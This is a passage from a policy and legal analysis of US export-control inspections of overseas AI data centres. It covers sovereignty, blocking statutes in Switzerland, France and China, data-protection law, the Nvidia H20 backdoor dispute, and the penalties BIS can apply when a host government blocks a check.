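The objection depends on the distinction between jurisdiction to legislate and jurisdiction to enforce. A government can accept that the United States may restrict the resale of American chips abroad and still object to US inspections on its own territory. For example, the United States legislates about conduct abroad when it forbids a Malaysian company to resell an American chip to a Chinese military laboratory, but it arguably enforces that law in Malaysia if it sends an official to Johor Bahru to check whether the company obeyed.

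### The Lotus judgment and what followed

The classic authority is the *Lotus* case. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* hit the Turkish ship *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas, killing eight people from the Turkish ship. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted Lieutenant Demons, a French officer on board. France argued that Turkey could prosecute him only if a rule of international law permitted it, while Turkey argued that it could do so unless a rule forbade it.

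In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, decided for Turkey, holding that states have wide discretion to apply their laws, in their own courts, to events abroad. But it added that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless custom or a treaty permits it. Turkey had stayed within this limit by prosecuting Demons in Turkey, but it could not have sent police to Marseille to question his crew.

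The judges split six to six, and the president's casting vote decided the case. *Dissenting Opinion by Mr. Moore* limits its disagreement to one article of the Turkish penal code. The close vote does little to weaken the rule on enforcement, because France and Turkey were arguing about the reach of Turkish criminal law, not about Turkish police acting in France.

Later authorities apply the rule to the collection of evidence. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, Britain had swept mines from Albanian waters without permission, partly to secure evidence about explosions that had damaged its ships. The International Court of Justice held that this violated Albanian sovereignty. The American Law Institute's 1987 restatement of foreign relations law states that law enforcement officers may work in another country only with its consent, "given by duly authorized officials of that state".

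A host government can apply this reasoning directly to an end-use check. The export control officer is a law enforcement agent gathering evidence of whether a company has obeyed American law, and an unfavourable check can end in a criminal case. An Nvidia engineer could look at the same racks without raising a question of sovereignty, because Nvidia cannot prosecute anyone. On this view, the objection holds even if the officer is polite and the operator has nothing to hide.

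The best American answer is that an officer who asks questions, and leaves when told to, exercises no "power". Diplomats often visit factories, and the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations lets embassies find out about conditions in the host country by lawful means. This argument is fairly convincing for a pre-license check that consists of a conversation and a look at the premises, but less so when the officer copies a tenant's records to see whether somebody broke the law. States disagree about voluntary inquiries of that kind, so much depends on who agreed to the visit and on the host country's laws.

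### When the host government has approved the visit

If the Malaysian government agrees to the visit near Johor Bahru, the objection from sovereignty largely disappears. A state can forbid such a visit on its territory, but its consent makes the visit lawful under international law as long as the officer stays within the agreed terms.

Governments and inspectors can still disagree about those terms, so BIS should name the records it wants to see in its request. If it asks only to "verify the end use", the host may expect to give a tour of the data hall, while the officer expects to see the allocation logs.

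It also matters who gave the approval. A trade ministry that wants the next delivery of chips may agree readily but have no authority over police matters or personal data. A government's silence is a poor basis for a visit, because the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the standard rules on state responsibility, holds that a state must actually have expressed its consent. BIS may notify only the company, so the government may never have received a request.

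### When only the operator has agreed

The operator can decide who enters its building, but it can't waive a right that belongs to the Malaysian state. Its consent means the officer is not trespassing and that nobody forced the company to open its records.

Some governments don't mind such visits, or don't hear of them. Others have made them a crime or forbidden their companies to help. These laws put both the officer and the operator at risk, but the operator usually has more to lose because it has staff and property in the country and no diplomatic status.

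### Swiss and French law

Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code makes it an offence to perform an official act for a foreign state on Swiss territory without authorisation. It also covers anyone who facilitates such an act, which could include an operator that shows a BIS officer round. Ordinary cases carry up to three years in prison. The federal department responsible for the subject can authorise the act, and politically important cases go to the Federal Council, Switzerland's government.

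The article covers any act that, in Switzerland, belongs to a public authority, not only criminal investigations. Under the Swiss Federal Council's *Goods Control Ordinance* (2016), SECO, the economic affairs agency, examines export licence applications and carries out controls on dual-use goods. A BIS official who did comparable work in a Zurich data centre would therefore probably need authorisation. Swiss financial law supports this reading, because it lets the Swiss regulator permit foreign supervisors to inspect banks in Switzerland. That provision would have little purpose if foreign officials could make administrative visits without permission.

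An operator's consent to an inspection is no defence under Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code, because the article protects the authority of the Swiss state. In 2021 the Federal Supreme Court upheld the conviction of an asset manager who had given client files to the US Department of Justice while his firm was seeking a non-prosecution agreement. The court accepted that a company may give foreign authorities information it is free to share, but this did not include non-public details that identified third parties. By the same reasoning, the operator of a Swiss data centre could probably send BIS its own equipment inventory but not a list of its tenants.

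French law 68-678 of 1968, which Parliament extended in 1980, forbids anyone to request, seek or communicate economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information that would serve as evidence in foreign "judicial or administrative" proceedings. It therefore covers administrative inquiries. An operator might argue that, in a pre-license check, it is only supporting an application for chips it wants to buy. That argument would be hard to make once the chips have arrived and BIS is checking whether the operator has misused them.

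France has no general procedure for licensing such disclosures. The law makes an exception for treaties and international agreements, so the safe way to disclose is through the French authorities. A company that receives a foreign request must report it. Since 2022, an economic security unit in the economy ministry has given an opinion within a month on whether the law applies.

The penalties are modest, up to six months in prison and €18,000 for an individual, and prosecutions are rare. In the best-known case, France's highest court in 2007 upheld a €10,000 fine on a lawyer who had sought information for American litigation. In 1987 the US Supreme Court held, in a case about the French aircraft maker Aérospatiale, that such laws do not stop American courts from ordering a party to produce evidence. Companies that could not comply with both such a law and an American court order have often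 feared the American penalty more.

### Chinese law

China has more of these laws than Switzerland or France and added two in 2026. Five of its measures could affect an end-use check there. Some are blocking laws, while others work by retaliation.

| Measure | What it forbids or punishes | Who may permit it | Does an administrative visit count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Criminal Judicial Assistance Law (2018) | Foreign criminal proceedings in China, and giving evidence or help to them | The competent Chinese authorities | Only if it serves a criminal case |
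| Blocking rules (2021) | Obeying a foreign restriction on trade with third countries after the Ministry of Commerce has prohibited compliance | The Ministry of Commerce | Not by itself |
| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (2021) | Carrying out a foreign state's discriminatory measures against Chinese citizens or companies | No procedure for approving a visit in advance | Possibly, if China regards the chip controls as discriminatory |
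| Decree 834 on supply chains (2026) | Unlawful collection of supply-chain information in China | Depends on the law that the collection would break | Possibly, if officials copy supplier or shipping records |
| Decree 835 on extraterritorial jurisdiction (2026) | Carrying out or assisting improper foreign measures | The Ministry of Justice, after approval by a group of government departments | Yes, if China identifies the visit as improper |

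The 2018 law is the one most often cited against foreign investigators. Willkie (2018) described it as essentially a blocking statute for criminal investigations. Article 4, as translated by the Chinese law firm Han Kun, requires approval before any foreign institution or individual carries out in China the criminal litigation activities the law covers, and before anyone in China supplies evidence for them.

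The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on International Mutual Legal Assistance* (2018) applies to "criminal cases". A routine end-use check is administrative, so on a plain reading the law does not cover it, but a check can become criminal later. Conventus Law (2018) made a similar point about companies' internal investigations, which are unlikely to be covered until foreign criminal investigators become involved. BIS uses the same special agents for both kinds of work, and a Chinese operator cannot know in advance whether its shipping log will end up in front of a grand jury. The risk is lowest for a pre-license check, because there has been no shipment to prosecute, and highest for a visit that follows a tip about diversion. In April 2024 seven Chinese authorities, including the Ministry of State Security, issued the first rules for implementing the law,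 on a trial basis, which an operator also has to consult.

China's blocking rules are a weaker basis for objecting to a visit. The Ministry of Commerce's *Rules on Counteracting Unjustified Extra-territorial Application of Foreign Legislation and Other Measures* (2021) were written for foreign laws that stop Chinese companies from trading normally with third countries. A Chinese company that meets such a restriction must tell the ministry within 30 days. The rules might cover an American ban on reselling servers from Shanghai to Moscow, but counting servers in Shanghai does not restrict trade. The ministry first used the rules in May 2026, to prohibit compliance with American sanctions on five Chinese oil refineries, according to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China’s Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026).

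The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国反外国制裁法* (2021), allows the Chinese government to list anyone who takes part, directly or indirectly, in drafting, deciding or implementing discriminatory restrictions on Chinese citizens or organisations. It can then take measures such as refusing them visas and freezing their assets. The implementing rules of March 2025, the State Council of China's *实施《中华人民共和国反外国制裁法》的规定* (2025), extend this to those who assist or support acts that endanger Chinese sovereignty, security or development interests. China could in theory list an export control officer or an American auditor. That would be a political decision, and an operator could not reliably find out beforehand what it would be.

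Decree 834 may matter more for the information an inspector collects than for the visit itself. Article 13 of the decree lets authorities act against unlawful collection of supply-chain information in China, according to CISTEC's *中国『産業チェーン・サプライチェーンの安全に関する国務院の規定』を公布* (2026), an analysis by a Japanese centre for export control. An inspector who photographs serial numbers and copies invoices is collecting supply-chain information. Whether the collection is unlawful depends on other rules, which gives officials considerable room to object.

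### Decree 835 and the Nuctech order

Decree 835, in force since 13 April 2026, comes closest to a general ban on helping foreign inspectors. The Ministry of Justice and other agencies decide whether a foreign measure is improper. They consider whether it violates international law or harms Chinese interests, and whether the conduct has an appropriate connection with the foreign state. If they find it improper, the text in Xinhua's *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial* (2026) prohibits any organisation or individual from implementing it or helping to do so. Chinese citizens and companies with a special need can apply for permission, which may be limited in scope.

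As translated in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”* (2026), the decree lets Chinese officials inspect the premises of anyone they suspect of helping a foreign authority and copy relevant materials. Those who break a prohibition order risk fines, trade restrictions and limits on sending data abroad. A Chinese company or citizen whose rights are harmed can sue whoever helped the foreign authority.

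Within five weeks, China had applied the decree to an administrative investigation. The European Commission was examining whether Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, had received foreign subsidies that distorted the European market. It asked Nuctech's European companies for employees' emails stored on the parent company's servers in China. On 15 May 2026 the Ministry of Justice declared the Commission's cross-border investigation improper and prohibited anyone from assisting it. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China’s Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules* (2026), the ministry said the Commission had made arbitrary demands for broad and unnecessary information located in China. MOFCOM added that the Commission had compelled Chinese banks to cooperate.

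This is strong evidence that an end-use check could count too, since the Nuctech case involved no criminal investigation. But the precedent is not exact, because the Commission demanded documents under threat of a fine, whereas a BIS officer usually asks for cooperation and may have the Chinese government's approval for the visit. The ministry would have trouble calling a check improper if the two governments had agreed on it. If BIS instead went straight to the operator and asked for a full customer list, the check would be much more like the Commission's demand.

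The order could also matter outside China. Squire Patton Boggs' *China's first prohibition order targets the EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation* (2026) notes that the order names no class of addressees and sets no territorial limit, and interprets it as aimed at the third parties whose help the Commission needs. Suppose a Chinese company owns a data centre near Johor Bahru and keeps its operating logs on a server in Shenzhen, and BIS asks the Malaysian subsidiary for the logs. Even if the Malaysian government did not object, Beijing could issue a similar order, and the subsidiary would then have to break Chinese law or fail the American check.

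Mei (2026), in *China's Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU's Extraterritorial Data Acquisition*, describes the same dilemma for Nuctech but notes that enforcement against companies with no assets in China would be largely symbolic. A Malaysian-owned operator with no business in China would therefore face less risk. It might still hesitate to show BIS the logs if its largest tenant were Chinese and could sue it in a Chinese court for doing so.

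New Chinese rules on outbound investment, in force since 1 July 2026, repeat these duties for evidence that people in China send abroad for investment-related disputes and foreign investigations. In Huxiu's *从资本出境到能力出境* (2026), lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons conclude that the relevant article restates existing obligations, including those on data security, and does not create new ones.

### Switzerland, Germany and India on American checks

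Neither Switzerland nor Germany appears to have published guidance telling companies what to do when BIS asks to visit. Their published advice is mostly about complying with American rules. Switzerland Global Enterprise, the Swiss export promotion body, gives the example of a Swiss firm that buys a high-speed camera from the United States and resells it to Brazil. The camera needed no American licence to enter Switzerland, but the firm needs one from BIS to send it on. The example shows that the EAR may apply to a Swiss company, but it doesn't cover whether the company may let an American official inspect the camera.

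Germany has accepted a permanent BIS office in Frankfurt, which covers Europe and Central Asia and, according to BIS, works closely with foreign governments and industry. Germany would be unlikely to host the office if it thought end-use checks were unlawful in principle, but hosting it does not amount to approving every visit. A German operator that wants certainty would need to ask its own authorities.

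India also hosts an export control officer, in New Delhi. The closest Indian statement on such inspections concerns American weapons, which are monitored under a separate programme. In July 2009 the opposition accused the government of surrendering sovereignty by accepting American end-use monitoring. Prime Minister Manmohan Singh told Parliament that any verification would follow a request, at a mutually acceptable time and place, and that the United States could not act unilaterally. BIS checks have a different legal basis, but India would probably expect at least the same conditions for inspecting a commercial data centre.

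### Accepting a visit to keep the chips coming

BIS explains its authority largely in terms of the exported goods. In *Regional End Use Monitoring*, a presentation for a Norwegian audience, Gonzales, a BIS officer in Frankfurt, cites the duty to produce records and the Export Control Reform Act. He adds that foreign recipients must tell BIS what has become of the goods "as a condition of receiving items subject to the EAR". This explains why a company that wants the goods might have to cooperate, but Gonzales does not mention any permission from Norway.

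The United States has three replies to the charge that it enforces its law abroad. It seeks consent before a visit, it attaches conditions to goods that nobody is obliged to buy, and it compels nobody, because an officer who is refused entry can only mark the report "unverified". Similarly, few people would say that a bank forces its way into a factory when it requires access to the accounts as a condition of a loan.

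A company with no real alternative does not consent in any useful sense. An operator near Johor Bahru that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a building and promised capacity to its tenants cannot easily do without Nvidia chips. If BIS puts the operator on a restricted list, the building may lose much of its value. Governments feel similar pressure. Under the policy Gonzales describes, BIS can add a company to the Unverified List when the company's government does not schedule a check in good time. The company then suffers for a decision it did not make, and will presumably lobby its government to change it.

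Such pressure works. In October 2022 BIS announced that it could move companies from the Unverified List to the stricter Entity List if a check did not take place within 60 days. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024) reports that China had allowed no checks for over two years before the announcement, and that BIS completed more than 130 there in the following year.

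Under international law, the pressure mostly does not make the consent invalid. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by the unlawful threat or use of force. At the conference that adopted the convention in 1969, a group of mainly developing countries proposed including economic and political pressure, but settled for a separate declaration condemning it. In 1986 the International Court of Justice did not regard American measures against Nicaragua, which included a trade embargo and a 90 percent cut in its sugar quota, as a breach of the rule against intervention. It would be hard to treat withholding AI chips more severely than those measures.

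The timing of an inspection demand considerably affects its fairness, if not its validity. An operator knows what it has accepted if it reads an inspection clause in its licence before ordering the servers. An operator that bought its servers without a licence in 2024, and is told in 2026 that it must open its tenants' records or get no more chips, is agreeing to a new condition. The United States may still be within its rights to stop selling, but it can't fairly describe that agreement as a term of the original sale.

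The operator's consent, even if freely given, does not answer the sovereignty objection. The American replies about conditions and compulsion show that the company was not forced, but the rule in the *Lotus* judgment protects the state, which may not have agreed to anything. In the Swiss case, the asset manager's own reasons for cooperating did not protect him from conviction. A licence condition can secure the operator's permission for an officer to enter, but only the host government can remove the objection that the officer is conducting a foreign inquiry on its soil.

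Pressure on the host government is harder to judge. Consent given to save a country's data-centre industry is probably legally valid, but a government that resents having given it can interpret it narrowly, delay the visit or refuse the next one. BIS would get more dependable access from an agreement that also gives the host something, such as faster licences or a copy of the findings.

### The separate complaint about American rules abroad

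Many governments and companies object more broadly that American export rules should not apply to a sale between two foreign companies. This objection concerns jurisdiction to legislate, and it would remain even if BIS stopped sending officers abroad and worked only from documents in Washington.

The *Lotus* judgment helps the United States because it left states free to legislate about conduct abroad unless a rule prohibits it. Many international lawyers now consider that too generous. The prevailing view is that a state needs a recognised link to the conduct, such as its territory, its nationals, effects within its borders or a threat to its security. The United States relies on the American origin of a chip or of the technology used to make it, and can also argue that advanced AI in the hands of a foreign military threatens its security.

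European governments rejected the argument from origin in 1982. The Reagan administration had tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline project with equipment made using American technology. The European Community replied that goods and technology have no nationality, and a Dutch court ordered one company to deliver despite the American ban. Washington withdrew the measures that November but kept its reexport controls. The EU's blocking statute of 1996 covers only the American laws listed in its annex, which do not include the EAR.

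China makes the complaint strongly but does not reject extraterritorial law as such. In Decree 835, it claims jurisdiction over conduct abroad that has an "appropriate" connection with China. GTAI, Germany's trade and investment agency, warns exporters that the Chinese export control law in force since December 2020 also applies abroad. China and the United States therefore disagree more about how close the connection must be than about whether such laws are permissible.

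The two disputes call for different remedies. Having Malaysian officials accompany every visit could answer the objection to foreign investigators, but a firm in Johor Bahru would still need a licence from Washington to sell its servers to certain customers. If the United States gave up its claim over resales between foreign companies, BIS would have less reason to visit. A Malaysian official who thinks the EAR should not apply in Malaysia may still admit an inspector because local companies need the chips. Another who accepts the EAR may insist that only Malaysians inspect Malaysian data centres.

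## The objection from data security

A government may allow American inspectors into a data centre and still worry about the information they take away. BIS needs only a few facts about each tenant to apply its rules, but the records containing those facts also describe the tenants' business and staff and the data centre's security.

### What else the records reveal

Tenants often keep the rental itself secret. A bank may not want anyone to know where it runs its fraud detection, and a rival operator could use a customer list to poach business.

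Operating logs can reveal more than a tenant's name. Suppose an allocation log shows one tenant using 2,048 H100s continuously for six weeks. At 40 percent utilisation, that comes to about 3 × 10^24 operations. A competitor who assumes a common ratio of training text to model size could infer that the tenant is training a model with roughly 160 billion weights, and could guess when it will be ready.

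User logs contain personal data such as names, email addresses and login times, and ownership files may include copies of directors' passports. If a defence ministry rents machines in the same building, a sudden jump in its use of them during a border crisis would interest any intelligence service, even one that couldn't see what the machines were doing. Network logs can list the addresses of the computers that manage the site and the software versions they run, and an attacker could check those versions against published security flaws.

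Operators also have to consider what happens to the records after an inspection. Anyone who broke into the central BIS database that Avellar and Grunewald propose would obtain inventories, floor layouts and photographs of AI data centres in many countries. The gaps that the Commerce Department OIG found in BIS's existing files will not reassure host governments.

American law offers some protection. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authority can lose their jobs and go to prison for up to a year, and the Export Control Reform Act keeps most of this information from the public. But the Act does not stop BIS from sharing it with other American agencies that enforce export controls.

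### Access ranked by exposure

The table runs from the least revealing kind of access to the most revealing.

| What inspectors see | What else they may learn | Use in an export check |
|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers on labels | Model and supplier of the servers | Confirming where the servers are |
| Inventory, rack map and photographs | Total capacity, floor plan, positions of locks and cameras | Choosing and documenting a sample |
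| Daily chip totals under tenant numbers | How fast each unnamed tenant is growing | Applying the licensing threshold |
| Contracts and ownership files | Names, prices, directors' personal details | Establishing who ultimately owns a tenant |
| Full copies of job, user and network logs | Project names, staff habits, network layout, security weaknesses | Finding linked tenants and linked sites |
| Tenants' programs, data and models | Almost everything a tenant wants to protect | Establishing the purpose of the work |

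Copying makes any of these more sensitive, because BIS can search a copy later and combine it with other records, and someone else can steal it.

Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as "invasive" and an audit of the computing power given to each customer as only "relatively invasive". That order makes sense for access to the premises, but it could easily be reversed for data security, because an auditor who sees every customer's usage learns far more about tenants than an inspector who reads 59 labels.

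### Article 36 of China's Data Security Law

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law requires organisations and individuals in China to get official approval before they give data stored in mainland China to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body. The law defines data as any record of information "in electronic or other form", according to DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), so the requirement covers a paper invoice or a list of serial numbers as well as sensitive logs.

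Chen (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, lists the article among China's blocking statutes. Unlike the 2018 law on criminal assistance, it is not limited to criminal cases, so a routine end-use check may well fall under it. The law does not define a law enforcement body, but a Chinese operator would be rash to assume that BIS's special agents don't belong to one. The King & Wood Mallesons lawyers conclude that commercial arbitrators generally fall outside the article. An auditor working only for Nvidia might also fall outside it, though probably not if the auditor passes the data to BIS.

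A company that hands over data without approval risks a fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan. If the consequences are serious, the fine rises to between 1 million and 5 million yuan (about $700,000), and the authorities can suspend the business or revoke its licence. They can also fine the managers responsible. A suspension would matter far more to a large operator than the fine.

### Article 48 of the EU's GDPR

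The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects only personal data. It generally would not apply if a data centre in Frankfurt told BIS that a particular company rents 800 chips, but the data centre would need a legal justification to reveal which of that company's employees had logged in.

Under article 48 of the GDPR, an order from a foreign court or authority to disclose personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, though the article does not rule out other lawful transfers. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection regulators, applies the article to any official request, so it would cover a request from BIS even if the company could refuse without penalty. In its *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025), the board also interprets the article as covering every way of making personal data accessible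 to a foreign authority, so showing an officer a screen could count as well as sending a file.

The operator needs a legal basis for disclosing the data and a separate ground for transferring them outside the EU. The request from BIS provides neither. The EDPB considers consent usually inappropriate as a basis for disclosure when a public authority is exercising its powers, and accepts a company's "legitimate interests" only in exceptional circumstances. The exceptions to the transfer rules are mainly for occasional disclosures, so they would be a poor ground for sending a report every six months.

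Under the guidelines, an operator that only processes data on a tenant's behalf must normally tell the tenant about the request without undue delay and should follow the tenant's instructions. A tenant with something to hide would then have time to stop work or refuse the request.

The EDPB also says that a company can't rely on its legitimate interests to store personal data it has no business reason to keep, just in case police or prosecutors ask for them later. Operators who keep logs for BIS should therefore omit individual users' names unless they need them for billing or security.

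BIS could instead ask an American parent company to get the data from its European subsidiary. The EDPB says article 48 does not apply in that case, but the subsidiary would still have to pass both tests before sending the data to its parent.

### The rules in Malaysia and Singapore

Neither Malaysia nor Singapore appears to have a general law like China's article 36. Both have data protection acts that restrict the disclosure of personal data and its transfer abroad.

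Malaysia's Personal Data Protection Act 2010, amended in 2024, allows a company to send personal data abroad if the destination offers adequate protection, or if the company takes reasonable precautions to ensure the recipient handles it properly. A written undertaking from BIS could help meet the second condition. The company also needs a lawful reason to disclose the data. The Act has an exception for preventing crime and for investigations, but an operator can't safely assume that it covers a foreign agency. An operator that breaks the disclosure rules risks a fine of up to 1 million ringgit, and those responsible can go to prison for up to three years.

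Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act 2012 requires a company to ensure that data it sends abroad receive a comparable standard of protection. The Act largely exempts business contact information, such as the name and office telephone number of a tenant's manager. Disclosing data without consent still requires a basis in the Act or another Singapore law, which a BIS request does not provide.

These acts would not normally stop an operator from giving BIS a company's name and its number of chips. The tenant's contract is a more likely obstacle. Operators usually promise confidentiality except where the law requires disclosure, and Malaysian law does not require disclosure for a voluntary American inspection. The simplest solution is to add a clause to new contracts that allows limited disclosure to export control authorities. Both countries also have official secrets acts and bank secrecy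 laws, which such a clause can't override.

In Gao (2026), *AI与算力出海遭遇“隐性门槛”*, the Chinese lawyer Liu Haiyan says that Chinese companies renting data-centre capacity in Singapore or Malaysia already have to explain who the end user is, what the computing is for and who ultimately benefits.

### A Chinese tenant near Johor Bahru

If BIS asks the Malaysian operator for the allocation logs for its Shanghai tenant, Malaysian law and the rental contract govern whether the operator may disclose them, because it made the logs and keeps them in Malaysia. BIS may also be able to demand some of the logs under the EAR.

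As worded, China's article 36 does not cover these logs. It applies to organisations and individuals in China and to data stored there, but the company and the data are both in Malaysia. The tenant's nationality does not affect whether the article applies.

A tenant that keeps its own copy of the logs in Shanghai, however, needs approval before giving that copy to BIS. If a Chinese company owns the data centre and stores the logs in Shenzhen, its employees there also need approval to release them. Opening the Shenzhen database on a screen in Johor Bahru may not avoid this requirement, since the King & Wood Mallesons lawyers warn that letting someone abroad view data stored in China may count as exporting it. An operator that expects inspections would do better to keep complete logs in Malaysia from the start.

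Logs in Hong Kong are probably outside the article. The Chinese term for where the data is stored, *jingnei*, means the mainland, as a translator's note from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. China Daily's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) uses a broader English phrase, "within the territory" of China.

The Malaysian operator could still face liability under article 2 of the law, which covers handling data abroad in a way that harms China's national security, the public interest, or the rights of Chinese citizens and companies. To use it, Beijing would have to argue that giving BIS the Shanghai company's logs caused such harm, whereas article 36 requires approval even for harmless data. As with an order under Decree 835, the threat would have little effect on an operator with no business in China.

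Cases like this may become more common. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China began admitting Nvidia's H200 chips case by case in August 2026, but that most of the chips each Chinese buyer may buy under its American licence must stay outside the mainland. The logs for those chips may well be outside the mainland too.

### The dispute over the H20

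China has also raised data security concerns about the chips themselves. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed to comply with American limits on sales to China. The regulator asked the company to explain alleged "backdoor safety risks" (Fortune, 2025). A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to get into or control a system.

The allegation came after Representative Bill Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill to track AI chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. In its statement, the Chinese regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions and said that, according to American AI experts, Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies had matured (Xinhua, 2025). Neither point shows that an H20 contained such a function, and China does not appear to have published a technical test that found one.

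Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that let anyone access or control them remotely. It argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent weakness for hackers to exploit. It cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. Nvidia made an exception for monitoring software that runs with the customer's knowledge and consent.

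Despite the denial, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). IBTimes UK's *Inside Nvidia–China Fallout* reported that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster called the chip unsafe and outdated, which suggests that security was not Beijing's only concern. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, repeated the denial that August.

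In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that lets customers monitor their chips and can indicate which country the chips are in. Foster said in November 2026 that Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could build the location checks called for in the proposed Chip Security Act, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Being able to add a location check does not mean that the H20 had a secret one. But Nvidia's emphasis on consent is less reassuring now that the company requires some foreign cloud companies to use its monitoring software.

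The Chip Security Act would allow facility inspections as one way to verify where chips are, alongside company declarations and signals from the chips. Avellar and Grunewald rate such signals as "not invasive", because nobody has to enter the building. China's reaction to the H20 shows that a government may still prefer inspectors it can watch to hidden functions in a chip. The draft tries to address that fear. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, it avoids mandatory kill switches and prohibits features that could weaken cybersecurity.

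### Protecting the data during an inspection

BIS and the host can agree beforehand on which fields of the logs inspectors may see. To apply the threshold, inspectors need a number for each tenant and one for its ultimate parent, the country of the parent's headquarters, the type and quantity of chips, and the times of use. They don't need user names, prices, job names or network addresses. Limiting inspectors to the fields they need would protect most of the sensitive material, but they would lose useful clues, such as one tenant paying another's bill. The agreement could let them request further fields if the first ones are inconsistent.

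Operators can also redact records, preferably by hiding whole columns and never individual rows, because an operator allowed to delete rows could remove an undeclared tenant from the records. If every row remains, inspectors can still compare the total chip-hours recorded with the number the site can provide.

Replacing tenants' names with numbers protects their identities but makes ownership harder to check. Suppose a site has 200 tenants and the inspectors open 29 ownership files at random. If 20 of the 200 files give a false parent, the inspectors have at least a 95 percent chance of opening one of them. If only one file is false, such as that of the Singapore subsidiary with 100 chips in the earlier example, the chance of opening it is about 15 percent.

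A better rule would be to open the file of every tenant with at least 100 chips. A site with 8,000 chips can have at most 80 such tenants at one time. A Chinese group could still hide behind 16 companies with 50 chips each, but it would have to set up and run all of them.

Inspectors can read the records on site and leave without a copy. For 200 tenants, a month of daily summaries comes to 6,000 lines, too many to check reliably by eye. The inspectors could instead use the operator's computer to run an agreed calculation that adds up the chips for each parent company, and take home only the results. But then their supervisors in Washington could not check the work, and BIS would have little evidence if it wanted to penalise the operator.

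A sealed copy would partly solve this. The operator or a ministry would keep the full file in the host country, and the inspectors would take away its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. In a dispute, BIS could ask to see the original and check that it was unchanged. But the host country could refuse, so BIS would depend on its cooperation in the cases that mattered most. Reading the data on site also doesn't avoid the GDPR or, probably, China's article 36, because the operator still makes the data available to a foreign official.

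A host may also object to an American officer connecting a laptop to a server. For attestation, one of the operator's employees could instead enter a random number supplied by the inspector, who could check the signed answer on a separate computer. Someone would then have to make sure that the server being tested has no outside connection.

Photographs need limits too. Scher and Thiergart advise that permanent verification cameras should focus on the chips, and the same rule would suit an inspector's hand-held camera. A close-up of a label reveals little about locks or cabling, but it also shows less about where the server stands. The host could review the pictures before the inspector leaves, as long as any deletion is recorded.

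Host officials can enforce all these limits during the visit and keep the list that matches tenant numbers to names. Their presence would reassure the host government more than the tenants, who may not want the host to see their business either. Involving them also means more people could warn the operator beforehand. BIS could reduce that risk by telling the officials the date but not which servers or past days it will check.

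None of these measures offers much protection once inspectors examine a tenant's programs and data, because inspectors can't judge the purpose of the work without learning what it is. BIS would do better to leave such examinations out of ordinary inspections, unless a tenant offers one to support a claim to the recommender exception.

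## What follows when a government blocks a check

If a host government refuses an inspection, BIS cannot enter the data centre, but it can make it much harder for the operator to buy more American technology. It does this by putting the operator on the Unverified List or the Entity List. Since October 2022, BIS has been prepared to list companies because their governments blocked a check, even if the companies themselves were willing to allow it.

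### What each list costs a company

BIS can put a company on the Unverified List for much the same reasons that lead to an "unverified" rating. These include the host government ignoring, delaying or refusing the request to visit, according to BIS's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022).

To add a party to the Entity List, the US government needs reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the party has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The consequences of being listed are much heavier. The table draws on a comparison by the law firm WSGR and on BIS's rules.

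| | Unverified List | Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| Who adds a company | BIS | A committee of the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury, by majority vote |
| Goods that needed no licence before | The company must first sign a statement for the seller | Usually need a licence, which BIS usually refuses |
| Goods that already needed a licence | Still need one, and licence exceptions no longer apply | Still need one, and BIS usually refuses it |
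| How a company gets off the list | It satisfies BIS that it is genuine | The committee agrees unanimously |

A company on the Unverified List promises in the statement to cooperate with checks on any American goods it dealt in during the previous five years. It can sign in good faith and still be unable to keep the promise if its government turns the inspectors away.

Being put on the Unverified List would have a modest formal effect on the operator near Johor Bahru. Its AI chips already need a licence, and it would have to sign extra paperwork to receive cables or cooling equipment. The damage to its reputation could be worse. In February 2022 BIS put two subsidiaries of the Chinese drug manufacturer WuXi Biologics on the list, and the group's shares fell by more than a fifth in a day.

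An Entity List entry would threaten the operator's whole business, because it normally covers everything subject to the EAR, including ordinary spare parts. The 1,000 servers already in the building would keep running, but the operator would struggle to repair them with American parts and could probably not buy the next generation. An operator that plans to expand therefore has far more to lose than one that has finished buying.

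### Sixty days, then sixty more

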